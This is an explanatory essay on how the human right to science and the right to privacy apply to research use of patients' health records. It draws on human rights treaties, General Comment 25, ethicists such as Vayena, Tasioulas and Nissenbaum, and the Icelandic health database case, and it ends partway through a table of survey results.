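# The Right to Science and the Right to Privacy in Health Data

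## The two rights and the health data they both concern

The right to science is the human right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits and, under most interpretations, to take part in research. The right to privacy is the human right against arbitrary interference with private life, which includes information about a person's health. Both appear in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, and each appears in one of two 1966 treaties. They can conflict over medical records, because many studies need data about identifiable patients who have not been asked for consent.

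Suppose a university team asks a hospital group for the records of a million patients. Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer late, and the team is looking for early signs of it, such as a run of slightly odd blood results or weight loss noted two years before the diagnosis. The team needs so many records because, if one person in ten thousand develops the cancer each year, a million records yield only about a hundred new cases a year.

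Researchers cannot practicably ask a million patients for consent before using their records. At five minutes per patient, this would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 46 years of one employee's time. Some patients have moved and others have died, and in a study of a lethal cancer, those who died are among the most important to include. Another team with a different question would have to ask everyone again. Yet the records contain information that patients may have told only their doctor.

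### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient to treat them. It usually contains the patient's name, date of birth, address and patient number, along with diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, scans and letters between doctors. It also contains notes that staff type in their own words. These notes can be the most revealing part, because patients confide habits and stigmatising conditions as well as symptoms (Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans, 2017, *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing*).

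Staff write these records for care, which makes them less reliable for research. Clinicians short of time leave things out, patients who went to another hospital have gaps in their files, and few notes mention housing, work or other social causes of illness. Šuster and colleagues cite a finding that even clinics dealing with weight were less likely to recognise obesity in young men, possibly because staff saw them as stocky. For the cancer team, a record that doesn't mention weight loss is therefore weak evidence that the patient lost no weight, and adding another million records of the same kind would not fix that.

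Secondary use is the use of health data for a purpose other than the care for which staff collected it. The cancer study is one example, and training a machine-learning model on the same records would be another. *The Dynamics of Big Data and Human Rights* (Vayena and Tasioulas, 2016) describes how researchers typically pool many patients' records, link them to other databases and then query the combined data. Linking is hard to do without names. To learn which patients later died of the cancer, someone has to match hospital files to a death register, which requires knowing that two entries concern the same person.

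How much the researchers themselves can learn about who is who depends on the form in which they receive the data.

- **Identifiable data** can be traced to a person directly, by a name or patient number, or indirectly, by a combination such as a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis.
- **Pseudonymised data** carry a code in place of the name. The patient becomes number 48213, and the hospital keeps a key that turns the code back into a name. The team can follow 48213 from a blood test in 2019 to a diagnosis in 2022 without learning who it is, and the hospital can still warn that patient's doctor if something urgent turns up.
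- **Anonymous data** cannot reasonably be linked to a person by anyone likely to try. A table of new cases by year and region would normally qualify.

Deleting names does not by itself make data anonymous. A file that lists the dates of each patient's visits may still single people out, because few patients share the same sequence of dates. Anonymity also depends on what other people know and what their computers can do, so it can change over time. Vayena and Tasioulas warn that new methods may make it possible to re-identify people in data that once seemed safe, and add that some health research cannot succeed without identifiable data.

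### What the texts say and whom they bind

Article 12 of the Universal Declaration says that "No one shall be subjected to arbitrary interference with his privacy" and gives everyone the protection of the law against such interference. Article 27 gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", in the same sentence as the right to take part in cultural life and enjoy the arts. According to PBS's *How science became a human right*, the drafters had a recent model for this right in the American Declaration, a regional text that had recognised science as a human right a few months earlier.

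The United Nations first planned a single treaty to turn the Declaration's principles into obligations. After a long debate in its 1951–52 session, the General Assembly asked for two, one for civil and political rights and the other for economic, social and cultural rights. That decision put the rights to privacy and science into separate treaties, which place different obligations on states.

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Article 15 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". It also commits states to take steps for "the development and the diffusion of science and culture" and to respect the freedom that research needs. Because Article 15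 also protects authors' material interests in their scientific work, both a company that wants to withhold its data and a researcher who wants to see them can appeal to it.

The covenant refers to enjoying the benefits of scientific progress, while the Declaration refers to sharing in scientific advancement. People who think the right includes doing research, as well as benefiting from it, cite the Declaration's wording. The UN committee that monitors the covenant did not publish its full interpretation of the science clause, General Comment 25, until 2020.

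A state that joins the civil and political covenant undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights in it, even if the state is short of money. Under the other covenant, a state promises to do as much as its means allow towards "achieving progressively" the rights in it. A patient whose privacy the state has breached can therefore point to a present failure. Someone who would have benefited from a study that never took place has a harder case, because the duty is to move towards a goal and the loss is difficult to trace to any one decision. The duties work differently, but neither covenant ranks one right above the other.

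Article 17 does not mention consent, although the drafters required it in Article 7 of the same covenant, which forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone "without his free consent". Anyone who argues from Article 17 that the hospital must ask its patients has to show that not asking would make the interference with their privacy "arbitrary" or "unlawful", and reasonable people read "arbitrary" differently.

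As treaties, the covenants bind only the states that have ratified or acceded to them, according to the United Nations' 1996 fact sheet *The International Bill of Human Rights*. Most of the world's states now have, with 174 parties to the economic, social and cultural covenant and 175 to the civil and political one. But the exceptions matter for research. The United States has ratified the covenant that protects privacy but only signed the one that protects science, and China has done the reverse. Because the treaties are addressed to states, our hospital group will mostly encounter the two rights through national law.

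The Declaration's legal status is less clear. In 1948, forty-eight states voted to adopt it as "a common standard of achievement", with none against and eight abstaining. The Australian Human Rights Commission takes the standard view that a declaration carries moral weight but is not legally binding. Vayena and Tasioulas hold that both articles are binding because the Declaration has become part of customary international law, the rules that states create by consistently acting as though they were obliged to. A UN conference in Tehran in 1968 gave this view some support by proclaiming that the Declaration "constitutes an obligation for the members of the international community". But customary law depends on what states do, and Vayena and Tasioulas themselves say that the right to science has had comparatively little sustained attention even from human rights scholars. Their claim therefore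 looks safer for the right to privacy in Article 12 than for the right to science in Article 27.

Their argument depends little on whether the United States ratifies the covenant. They treat human rights primarily as moral rights, which people have simply because they are human, and they use that morality to interpret the legal texts. On this view, an American patient has a right to science even if the Senate never approves the covenant. If rights exist only where a law creates them, the right to science is much weaker in some countries than in others.

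### Where the debate came from

Lawyers and ethicists had argued about privacy and medical research for decades before anyone gave the right to science much of a role in the debate. Effy Vayena, a health ethicist then at the University of Zurich, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law then at King's College London, introduced it through their work on citizen science. In *We the Scientists*, Vayena and Tasioulas (2015) defined citizen science as active participation by non-professionals that goes beyond being the subject of someone else's study. They wanted an ethical framework for it with the right to science at its core, and they stressed an entitlement to take part in research that they thought almost everyone had neglected.

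Their paper of the following year, published in a journal of the Royal Society, moved from volunteers to patients, who may not know that a study exists. It framed the problem in the terms that later writers adopted. Vayena and Tasioulas wrote that the two rights "may appear to be on a collision course", since there seems to be a duty to enable the use of identifiable data and a rival duty to protect the people the data identify. They argued that a careful account of what each right requires would remove most of the conflict.

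Tasioulas presented the argument to engineers in the 2016 Van Hasselt Lecture at Delft University of Technology, and the Australian broadcaster ABC published a version for general readers that November. Pooled health records are the main example in that version, *Big Data, Human Rights and the Ethics of Scientific Research* (Tasioulas, 2016). He told his audience that hospitals and researchers were getting far less out of such records than they could, and that privacy concerns were one of the main reasons.

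Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans, computational linguists in Antwerp who worked with the records, made the same complaint in a 2017 review of clinical natural language processing. This field uses software to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes. Earlier researchers had attributed its slow progress to difficult access to data, limited collaboration between research groups, and little sharing of code and trained models. Šuster and colleagues mainly blamed access, and the strict policies that hospitals applied because the notes were sensitive.

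The review's examples show how little data was available. One much-used collection covered more than 58,000 hospital admissions, but all of them came from the intensive care units of a single American hospital. Another contained 841 annotated records. Several collections already used in published research later shrank or disappeared, probably for legal reasons, so other groups could not check the results. The review suggested substitutes, including the records of dead patients, posts on social media and veterinary notes. Linguists could get access to a repository of some 40 million documents from animal clinics in Britain and Australia more easily than to the notes of a local hospital.

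The evidence that access was the main cause is only suggestive. It rests largely on a comparison with software that reads published biomedical papers, which were easy to obtain and where progress had been faster. But clinical notes, unlike edited papers, are full of abbreviations and half-sentences, so they may simply have been harder for software to read. The review also describes European law as allowing scientific use of health data only with explicit consent or where patients have made the data public. This omits the separate research provision in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

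In the conclusion of their review, Šuster and colleagues wrote, "Perhaps, it is time to rethink the right to privacy in health". Citing Tasioulas, they pointed to its "uneasy relationship" with the right to science, but they did not say what the rethought right would contain.

This describes the field in 2017. The General Data Protection Regulation did not apply until May 2018, and general-purpose language models can now read clinical notes without first being trained on a few hundred annotated ones. The shortage of annotated notes therefore matters less than it did, but the cancer team's difficulty remains, because even the best model cannot find the early signs of a disease in records it does not have access to.

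If the hospital group refuses the request, about a hundred people a year will still learn of their cancer as late as patients do now, but if it agrees, strangers will receive the medical histories of a million people who came to it for treatment. The group has to decide whether it can respect both rights at once and, if so, on what conditions it may release the records of patients whose consent it has not sought.

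## What the right to science asks of those who hold health data

Without a right to science, the hospital group could grant or refuse the cancer team's request as it liked. A right changes that only if it imposes a duty on someone. International law puts the duties on states, and it is much less clear what a hospital owes, or whether a researcher can demand anything from it.

### From interests to duties

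Vayena and Tasioulas name four interests behind the right to science: knowing how the world works, achieving something through one's own efforts, working with others towards a shared goal, and health, which science serves through the treatments it makes possible. They prefer this open-ended list to the usual appeal to human dignity, which they think people often invoke without saying what it means.

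For Vayena and Tasioulas, an interest grounds a right only if it can impose a duty on someone else, and that duty must be possible to carry out and not unduly burdensome. Someone with pancreatic cancer has a strong interest in a test that would have found it two years earlier, but no one owes them a test that doesn't exist. They give the example of a police officer who asks a suspicious-looking person for identification. The person has an interest in staying anonymous, but a duty on the police never to ask would let too much crime go undetected.

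The duties depend on what is possible and affordable, which changes over time. When the United Nations adopted the covenants in 1966, clerks would have needed years to search a million patient files on paper. Now a computer can do most of that work. On this reasoning, a hospital may owe researchers a kind of access today that no hospital could have owed them in 1966.

Vayena and Tasioulas also see no moral reason to limit the duties to states. They write that organisations controlling large scientific databases "may have obligations to make such data sets accessible to other researchers", even if those organisations already use the data for science. They don't say how much cost or risk would cancel the obligation.

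The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2026), in *What could a human right to participate in science be?*, also assigns duties to many parties. In his account, a teacher who tells a girl that science is not for her fails to respect the right, and a laboratory that lets colleagues belittle her fails to protect it. Government is mainly responsible for giving everyone a fair chance through schools and universities. Wolff is writing about people shut out of scientific careers and does not discuss data, but if laboratories can have duties under this right, hospitals presumably can too.

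### Taking part as well as benefiting

Vayena and Tasioulas think the right to science adds to existing human rights because it covers taking part in research, not just benefiting from it. A patient who cannot get an effective drug can already complain under the rights to health and to an adequate standard of living, so a right that covered only the products of science would largely repeat those rights.

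This explains how a right to take part would be distinctive, but it doesn't prove that the right exists. Human rights overlap a good deal, and one may simply repeat part of another. *The CIRCULAR model* (2026), a paper on citizen-initiated research into the heart condition atrial fibrillation, treats citizens' involvement as part of the right to health. Wolff considers whether a general right to take part in activities one values would cover science along with poetry and the arts, but leaves the question open.

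Wolff also reads the plain wording of the Declaration and the covenant as giving people the rights of "a consumer and not a producer", because the Declaration uses "participate" for cultural life but only "share" for science. This reading depends heavily on the English text. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights pointed out in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Declaration, which are equally official, use the verb "participate" for science too. The Committee added that the covenant's drafters meant to develop the Declaration's article, and concluded that the right includes taking part in science.

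Wolff accepts that legal opinion has settled on this reading and offers moral reasons for it. He says that people excluded from science lose a way to flourish and to contribute to other people's lives, as well as a chance to amaze them. The legal scholar Samantha Besson goes further, arguing that people can enjoy the good of science only by taking part in it together, so participation is the core of the right.

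In their 2015 paper, Vayena and Tasioulas count a wide range of activities as participation, from a scientific career to volunteering for an ordinary clinical trial. They order citizen science by how much control the volunteers have:

1. Volunteers supply observations or data to a project that professionals run.
2. They help to pay for the project, set its agenda or govern it.
3. They and the professionals run it as rough equals.
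4. They design and carry out the project themselves.

According to the paper, states and other institutions should do more than leave such people alone. They should teach the basic science that participants need and give citizen scientists access to funding, ethical oversight and journals. Vayena and Tasioulas also expect participation to spread, and cite evidence that volunteers on environmental projects often move on to advocacy.

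One of the best-known patient-led studies concerned amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses and kills. In 2008 a small Italian trial suggested that lithium, a psychiatric drug, slowed the disease. Patients on PatientsLikeMe, a website where people record their own symptoms and treatments, started taking lithium without waiting for a larger trial and logged what happened. The company's researchers then matched 149 patients who had taken lithium with 447 whose disease had followed a similar course, and reported in 2011 that the drug had made no difference after twelve months. Randomised trials had the same result. *Open Humans*, a paper about a platform for sharing personal data with researchers, cites the ALS studies that PatientsLikeMe users began as an example of patient involvement.

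Wolff's main worry about citizen science is that untrained people researching their own health will search the internet for whatever supports their existing beliefs. The ALS patients presumably hoped that lithium worked, but their own data showed that it did not. However, they had professional help with the analysis, and the comparison would have been much easier to misread without the matching.

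Projects like this fit badly into ordinary ethics review, which assumes that an institution employs the researchers. *Adapting Standards* (Vayena and Tasioulas, 2013) lists six differences that might matter for oversight, including self-experimentation and the lack of an institution, and calls for review adapted to them. Vayena and Tasioulas later complained that citizen science projects sometimes fail review because committees apply privacy standards meant for other kinds of research. They propose letting volunteers choose in detail what they share and helping them understand the choice.

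The ALS patients chose to record their symptoms where others could use them. The cancer study is different, because a patient whose hospital file goes to a research team without her knowledge isn't participating at any of the four levels. The participation half of the right is therefore a reason to tell patients about studies, let them contribute data if they wish and give them some say in what researchers do. It is only a weak reason to release the records of people who haven't been asked, so the case for doing that has to rest on the benefits of the research.

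Patients can have a say in a study without running it. In 2012, Farida Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, included "opportunities for all to contribute to the scientific enterprise" in the right to science. Alexandra Xanthaki, who now holds the post, is an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Her *Right to participate in science* (Xanthaki, 2024) describes how patients have had a say in HIV research. In the Denver Principles of 1983, people with AIDS rejected the label of "victims" and claimed a part in decisions about their lives. Community advisory boards, made up of people living with a disease, now advise the scientists and companies that study it. A board can propose studies, object when researchers leave a group out and question whether a procedure is worth doing.

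Xanthaki wants people with a disease to have an equal voice at every stage of research if they want one, and to be able to refuse to take part without risking their treatment. Her account of the boards draws mainly on a submission from the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, so it shows what a good board can do rather than what a typical one achieves. The hospital group could set up a similar board to review requests for records. This would give some patients a voice, but it would not count as consent from the other million.

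### What General Comment 25 requires

The General Comment is the most detailed official account of the right to science, but it does not bind states. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann argue in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that its influence therefore depends on its legitimacy. The Committee divides the right into five elements: availability, accessibility, quality, acceptability and freedom of research.

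In *Implementing the human right to science*, Molnár-Gábor (2024) worked out what the Comment could mean for health data, although the Comment was not written with hospital records in mind. This was a step towards her argument about how to interpret EU data protection law. The table shows her reading of the Comment alongside the Committee's requirements.

| Element | What the Committee asks of states | What Molnár-Gábor takes it to mean for health data |
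|---|---|---|
| Availability | Make sure that research happens and that its results spread | Provide well-resourced infrastructure for research data |
| Accessibility | Open the uses of science, information about its risks and the chance to take part to everyone, without discrimination | Create ways for researchers to obtain data, explain the risks of processing, and include patients with rare diseases |
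| Quality | Rely on the most up-to-date science that others can verify | Keep data easy to find, combine and reuse, with up-to-date security and ethical review of projects |
| Acceptability | Build ethical standards into research, including consent and privacy | Assess the risks and keep the use of data proportionate to them |

Under availability, the Committee also wrote that "research data funded by States should be accessible to the public". This applies far more naturally to the cancer team's findings than to the million histories behind them. Staff at a public hospital make patient files to treat people, and those files become research data, if at all, only when a team extracts them for a study. Publishing them would also violate the standards that the Committee set under acceptability.

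The Committee sorts states' obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. To respect the right, a state must not interfere with it unjustifiably, for example by obstructing international collaboration. A health ministry would need a good reason to refuse a team only because it was foreign. To protect the right, a state must stop others from interfering with it, including private bodies that block access to knowledge, and must protect people from unethical research. To fulfil it, a state must pass laws, spend money and build institutions. Molnár-Gábor describes shared data infrastructure as one possible way to do this.

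These duties apply differently to public and private hospitals. A public hospital will often count as part of the state. A private one has no direct obligations under the covenant, but the state may have to regulate it.

Twelve core obligations take priority over the rest. A state that fails to meet one must show that it has made every reasonable effort, given its resources. Molnár-Gábor identifies eight as especially relevant to health data. One requires states to remove laws, policies and practices that "unjustifiably limit access" to scientific information, and another requires them to lift restrictions on research that Article 4 of the covenant does not allow. Others call for a national plan for science, public money for research where the need is greatest, and training so that health professionals can use the results.

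Under Article 4, any limit on the covenant's rights must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee takes this to require proportionality as well. If several measures would protect patients adequately, the state should choose the one that restricts rights least, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. If a country forbade any research on records without a signed consent form, even when the patient was dead and the researchers would never see a name, its government would have to explain why a less restrictive rule would not protect patients adequately.

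The Committee says little about privacy and consent. Its list of ethical standards includes that "privacy and confidentiality should be respected" and that "the autonomy and free and informed consent of participants should be guaranteed". This is the Comment's only mention of privacy. The Committee returns to consent several times, but does not say whether a patient becomes a "participant" when a researcher opens her file. If she does, the cancer team needs her agreement. Otherwise, the team must respect her privacy, but the Committee does not say how. Much of the later disagreement over consent comes from this gap.

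The Committee was clearer about Indigenous peoples. It asks for genuine consultation to obtain their free, prior and informed consent whenever research affects them. Individual consent forms may not meet that requirement. Harris and Wyndham (2015) explain in *Data Rights and Responsibilities* that a group might need its own protection because combined data can stigmatise a whole community even when nobody can identify any member.

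The passages on artificial intelligence are mostly about discrimination. The Committee wants states to ensure that the designers of autonomous systems avoid discrimination. It also wants people to be able to get an explanation of a system's decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Companies should have to prevent discrimination "at both the input and output levels". For a hospital that supplies training records, the input level would include which patients are missing from those records. The Committee also calls it crucial "to regulate the ownership and control of data according to human rights principles", citing the inequality that arises when some companies can collect and exploit data on a massive scale.

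Xanthaki's 2024 report adds little on AI, but she objects to presenting science uncritically as the solution to problems that science has partly caused, and she names AI and big data among the causes.

Molnár-Gábor's reading of the precautionary principle is generous to researchers. The principle calls for action against serious harm even when the science is uncertain, and she takes it to mean that people must accept some risks of data processing to avoid worse harms, such as threats to health. But the Committee's list of unacceptable harms also includes those imposed "without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected", so a patient who objects to the release of her record could cite the same principle.

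### Whether anyone can enforce it

The Committee states that the right to science "is enforceable and is therefore also justiciable", meaning that a court can rule on it. The Committee also gives states wide discretion over how to realise the right and allows them to do so progressively. These positions are compatible because some parts of the right are much easier to enforce than others. The ban on discrimination applies immediately, so a patient whom a public research programme turned away because of her ethnicity would have a strong claim. It would be much harder to win a claim that the government should have built a better data system.

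The right has usually been secondary to other rights in litigation. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights referred to the right to benefit from scientific progress when it ruled against Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, but it found violations only of other rights, including the right to private life. In *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (2019), a couple who had had fertility treatment complained to the Committee, partly about Italy's restrictions on embryo research. The Committee declared the science part of the complaint inadmissible but found a violation of the right to health. Individuals can bring such complaints only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, and most parties to the covenant have not.

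Neither case was about access to data. Advocates of the right to science make the most specific argument about it. In *Advocating for science progress as a human right*, Porsdam Mann, Donders and colleagues (2018) reviewed 52 studies of the right and found that access, whether to education, data or finished products, was the only theme in all of them, while 35 discussed participation.

They treat information about a person's own health as a benefit of science, so patients have a right to see it unless whoever withholds it can meet the tests in Article 4. However, they argue that other people's sensitive medical data should stay confidential and be used only with consent, because a leak could expose someone to discrimination or abuse. The rules that protect these data must themselves be proportionate.

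This is awkward for the cancer team because it comes from a paper that urges scientists to champion the right to science. The team could still appeal to the condition about proportionality. If researchers could work on the records with very little risk of a leak, that would weaken the main reason for requiring consent, and a rule that blocked the study might be disproportionate. Porsdam Mann and colleagues do not pursue that possibility.

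Harris and Wyndham, who worked on human rights at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, doubt that the covenant can settle who gets access to data. They point out that data are both a tool of research and one of its products. Everyone should benefit from data as a product. But if data are mainly a tool, the claim to use them may belong chiefly to trained scientists, and even they may have to accept limits where there is a risk. Harris and Wyndham write that Article 15 "does not provide the answers" about what this means for the public's access to data, including people's access to their own.

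The Committee told states to "actively facilitate" public participation in science, but Vayena and two co-authors, in *Internet of Things Devices, Citizen Science Research and the Right to Science*, call it unclear whether the right to science protects citizen scientists. If it does, data holders would have to decide whom to give access. Wolff warns that credentials are an unreliable guide, because some people with doctorates promote junk science and some Indigenous researchers with no formal qualifications have much to contribute. A hospital would do better to judge the study plan and security arrangements than the applicant's credentials.

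None of these sources gives a researcher a right to a particular dataset. At most, the cancer team can use the Comment to claim fair treatment, which means a lawful way to apply and restrictions that the state can justify as proportionate. The hospital group could turn the team down without violating anyone's right to science if the team's computers were insecure, or if a tenth of the records would answer the question. A state would find it much harder to defend laws that left every such team with no way to apply.

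## What the right to privacy protects in a health record

A patient may object to the release of her record for different reasons. She may fear that her employer will learn about her depression, or she may think that her notes are none of a stranger's business. The hospital group needs to know which, because a measure that meets one objection may not meet another. For example, a ban on discrimination would help with her fear about her employer, but it wouldn't stop strangers from reading her notes.

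Philosophers don't agree that a single right covers all of this. *The right to privacy unveiled* explains that some, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that the right to privacy is only a cluster of rights over one's property and person. Others, perhaps the majority, see it as a right of control, though they disagree about what one has the right to control. Vayena and Tasioulas set this dispute aside and assume that the right exists and protects several interests. One can then ask what a research team would have to do to damage each interest.

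### What a patient might object to

Drawing on the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, Vayena and Tasioulas treat reasonable control over how one presents oneself to others as one of the central interests that the right to privacy protects. People show different sides of themselves to a boss, a sister and a doctor, and they need some power to decide who sees what. Marmor asks only for reasonable control, which does not include stopping a neighbour from noticing a limp, so he thinks the right is narrower than people usually suppose.

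Research use of health records would most clearly violate a patient's interest in controlling how she appears to others if a researcher recognised her as a colleague and learned of an addiction she had kept from everyone at work. If the researcher saw only "patient 48213" and could not find out who that was, she would lose almost none of that control.

The right to privacy must protect more than control over one's health information. Someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to decide who sees her medical history, yet Vayena and Tasioulas point out that posting it in detail online would still violate her privacy. They argue that the right also protects an interest in not being humiliated.

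Patients also have an interest in avoiding discrimination and stigma. A team would violate this interest if it used the database to identify people likely to need expensive treatment and gave the list to an insurer, even if the list were accurate. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) adds that disclosure can hurt patients before anyone acts on it. They may feel shame or anxiety when others learn facts about them that they consider misleading or long past.

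Intimacy is a separate interest, because people form close relationships partly by telling a few people things they tell no one else. A Stanford dissertation, *A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy* (1989), bases its whole account of privacy on intimacy and control. Researchers could damage a patient's intimate life without any data leaving their computers, for example by mailing a questionnaire about a sexually transmitted infection to the home she shares with a husband who knows nothing about it.

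The right to privacy also protects a patient's trust in her doctor. A patient admits how much she drinks because she expects the doctor to use the answer for her care. If the hospital assured her that her notes would stay in the clinic and then sent them to a university, it would betray her trust even if the researchers never learned her name. Ploug considers trust between people valuable in itself, apart from its effect on treatment.

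Finally, a patient may not want anyone to read her record without permission, even if no harm follows. A researcher with access to named files might look up a neighbour out of curiosity, find nothing interesting and tell no one. The neighbour would never find out, but many people would say that he had wronged her. Vayena and Tasioulas accept that she has an interest in not having her record read this way, but deny that this interest always puts a duty on others. Much of their attempt to reconcile the two rights depends on that denial.

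### Confidentiality, privacy and data protection

Lawyers divide up the same ground differently, under three headings that overlap.

- **Confidentiality** is a duty that arises from a relationship. A doctor owes it to a patient who has told her something in confidence, and in many countries it continues after the patient's death. A stranger who guesses the diagnosis from the patient's appearance has not broken it.
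- **Privacy**, as a legal right, protects a person's private life whether or not she has confided in anyone. It mainly binds states.
- **Data protection** law governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people, secret or not. A hospital can break it by keeping records for longer than it needs them, even if no outsider ever sees them. The EU's version does not cover the dead or anonymous data.

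According to *The processing of health information*, which examines Icelandic law, the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that health information is an important element of private life. Processing it therefore interferes with the right to privacy, but a state can justify the interference with a public interest such as scientific research, if it meets certain legal requirements.

The Court does not always require proof that someone misused a record. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that her colleagues at the hospital had read her patient file. She could not prove it because the hospital's system did not keep a full log of who had opened the file. The Court still found a violation because Finland had failed to secure her records against unauthorised access.

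Privacy is different from security, though people often use the words interchangeably. For a series of US government surveys, Patel, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Trends in Individuals’ Perceptions regarding Privacy and Security of Medical Records*, defined privacy as having a say in who can collect, use and share one's record. They defined security as having safeguards against people who aren't permitted to see it. By these definitions, a hospital whose database no hacker could enter might still violate privacy by giving the wrong people permission to see records.

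### From the clinic to the laboratory

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, uses her theory of contextual integrity to explain when personal information reaches the wrong people. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy or keeping information still. Whether a flow preserves or violates privacy depends on whether it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care or education.

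Nissenbaum compares a flow of information with a norm by specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. A change in any of them can matter. She argues that a street camera changes the terms because passers-by can no longer see who is watching them. This is her reply to people who defend such cameras, who often say that anyone could have seen the passers-by anyway.

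The table applies her scheme to two journeys that information about one patient might make.

| | A blood sample goes to the hospital's laboratory | The record goes to the cancer team's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | Her doctor | The hospital group |
| Recipient | Staff who run the test | University researchers |
| Type of information | One sample and the reason for the test | Years of results, diagnoses and notes |
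| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | Without her agreement, for a study |

Few patients would object to the first data flow, though they rarely sign anything for it. In the second, everything except the data subject has changed. Nissenbaum treats such a change as a warning that the flow may breach a norm, but new flows can be acceptable. She judges them partly by the purposes of the setting, which in health care include curing disease and preventing contagion. Doctors already report certain infectious diseases to the authorities without asking the patient, and someone could defend the cancer study as a similar exception.

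But people disagree about what health care is for. Nissenbaum notes the dispute over whether prolonging an individual's life matters more than the average health of the population. Someone who thinks medicine exists for the patient being treated will probably see the study as an intrusion, while someone who thinks it exists for patients in general may see it as part of medicine's work. Her theory helps identify precisely where they disagree, but it probably cannot resolve the disagreement.

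The theory also explains why people who share a lot may still care about privacy. The ALS patients who logged their symptoms on PatientsLikeMe could, without contradicting themselves, have objected if their hospital had sent the same facts to an insurer. Vayena and Tasioulas make a similar point about people who tell a friend or physician something and don't want it passed on.

Nissenbaum criticizes rules that treat any use of data as acceptable once people have been notified and given a choice. On her account, consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flow of data to be appropriate.

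She is less confident about inference. She describes a "data chain", modelled on a food chain, in which analysts derive more revealing information from less revealing information. If the cancer team succeeds, a series of slightly odd blood results that means little today will become a warning of pancreatic cancer. The norms about who may see routine blood results may then be too loose for what those results reveal.

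### Relatives and groups

Inferences from a health record can also concern people other than the patient. Iceland's courts had to deal with this after a 1998 law authorised a central database of the nation's health records. The government licensed a private company, Íslensk erfðagreining (known abroad as deCODE genetics), to create and run it. *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, from Iceland's data protection authority, Personuvernd, explains that the company could obtain patients' records without their consent unless they opted out. It could also link these records to databases of family trees and genes.

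Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir was a small child when her father died in 1991. In 2000 her guardian asked the Medical Director of Health to keep her father's record out of the database. The director refused, because the law gave relatives no such right, and she sued. The case reached the Icelandic Supreme Court as *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003).

The Court held that she could not object on her father's behalf, since personal rights in Iceland end at death unless a statute provides otherwise. But it accepted that she might have her own privacy interest, because his record could reveal hereditary traits she shared and the state had offered no expert evidence to the contrary.

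The judges accepted that the planned encryption would make patients' identity numbers virtually impossible to read. But a person's age, municipality, marital status, education and profession, combined with a particular disease, might still identify them. The law did not specify which of these details would enter the database or what users would see when they queried it. The Court ruled that supervision by agencies and committees could not make up for the lack of clear rules in the statute, and it let her keep the record out of the database.

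*An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement* (Gertz, 2004) called the day of the ruling triumphant for the project's opponents. The project was already in doubt by then, and the company never built the database.

The judgment shows that a record can reveal information about a patient's children, but it does not give relatives a general veto over research. The Court relied heavily on the weakness of the safeguards, so a law with stronger ones might have defeated the daughter's claim. The Court also did not have to decide what happens when relatives disagree, because her father's two sons had consented to the case. The cancer team would face the same issue with its dead patients, since some pancreatic cancers run in families.

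A finding about a group can harm members whose own data nobody used, even if they have no family connection to anyone in the study. The protection that Harris and Wyndham thought groups might need, often called group privacy, therefore matters here too. Ploug cites a study of registry data that found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than the average person. He worries that such figures give people a new reason to look down on obese patients and to demand that they receive less help. In 1993, two surgeons argued in a medical journal that smokers should not be offered coronary bypass surgery.

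A research finding about obesity can add to the stigma an obese man faces and leave him less control over how others see him, even if his record never entered a registry. He could suffer from that stigma as much as anyone in the study, though nobody has read his file or broken a confidence, and anonymising the data would not have helped him.

Ploug offers no evidence that the obesity study had this effect. He treats the risk as a reason to require consent, so that patients can refuse to support research they consider harmful. But refusing would not protect the man, because the finding would apply to him anyway. Laws against discrimination would do more for him, and so might a patient board that could question the study before it began.

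### What patients keep from their doctors

Patients may tell their doctors less if they worry about who will read their notes. Ploug cites three studies in which between 12 and 15% of patients had withheld information because of privacy concerns. One of them, *Concern about security and privacy, and perceived control over collection and use* (Agaku, Adisa and colleagues, 2013), used the Health Information National Trends Survey, which asked American adults by post whether they had ever kept information from a healthcare provider because they were concerned about the privacy or security of their medical record.

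*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor* (Walker, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) compared the 2011 and 2014 rounds of the same survey, which the third study, by Campos-Castillo and Anthony, also used. Ploug's range therefore comes from one American survey, and "ever" could mean once, many years ago.

Other surveys have produced quite different figures. Patel and colleagues asked an almost identical question by telephone. Nong, Williamson and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination, trust, and withholding information from providers*, surveyed a panel a research organisation had recruited to represent the country. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns*, a study of women, pooled several rounds of the postal survey.

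| Study | Respondents and method | Share who had ever withheld information |
|---|---|---|
| Agaku and colleagues | 3,959 US adults by post, 2011–12, with a response rate of 36.7% | 12.3% |
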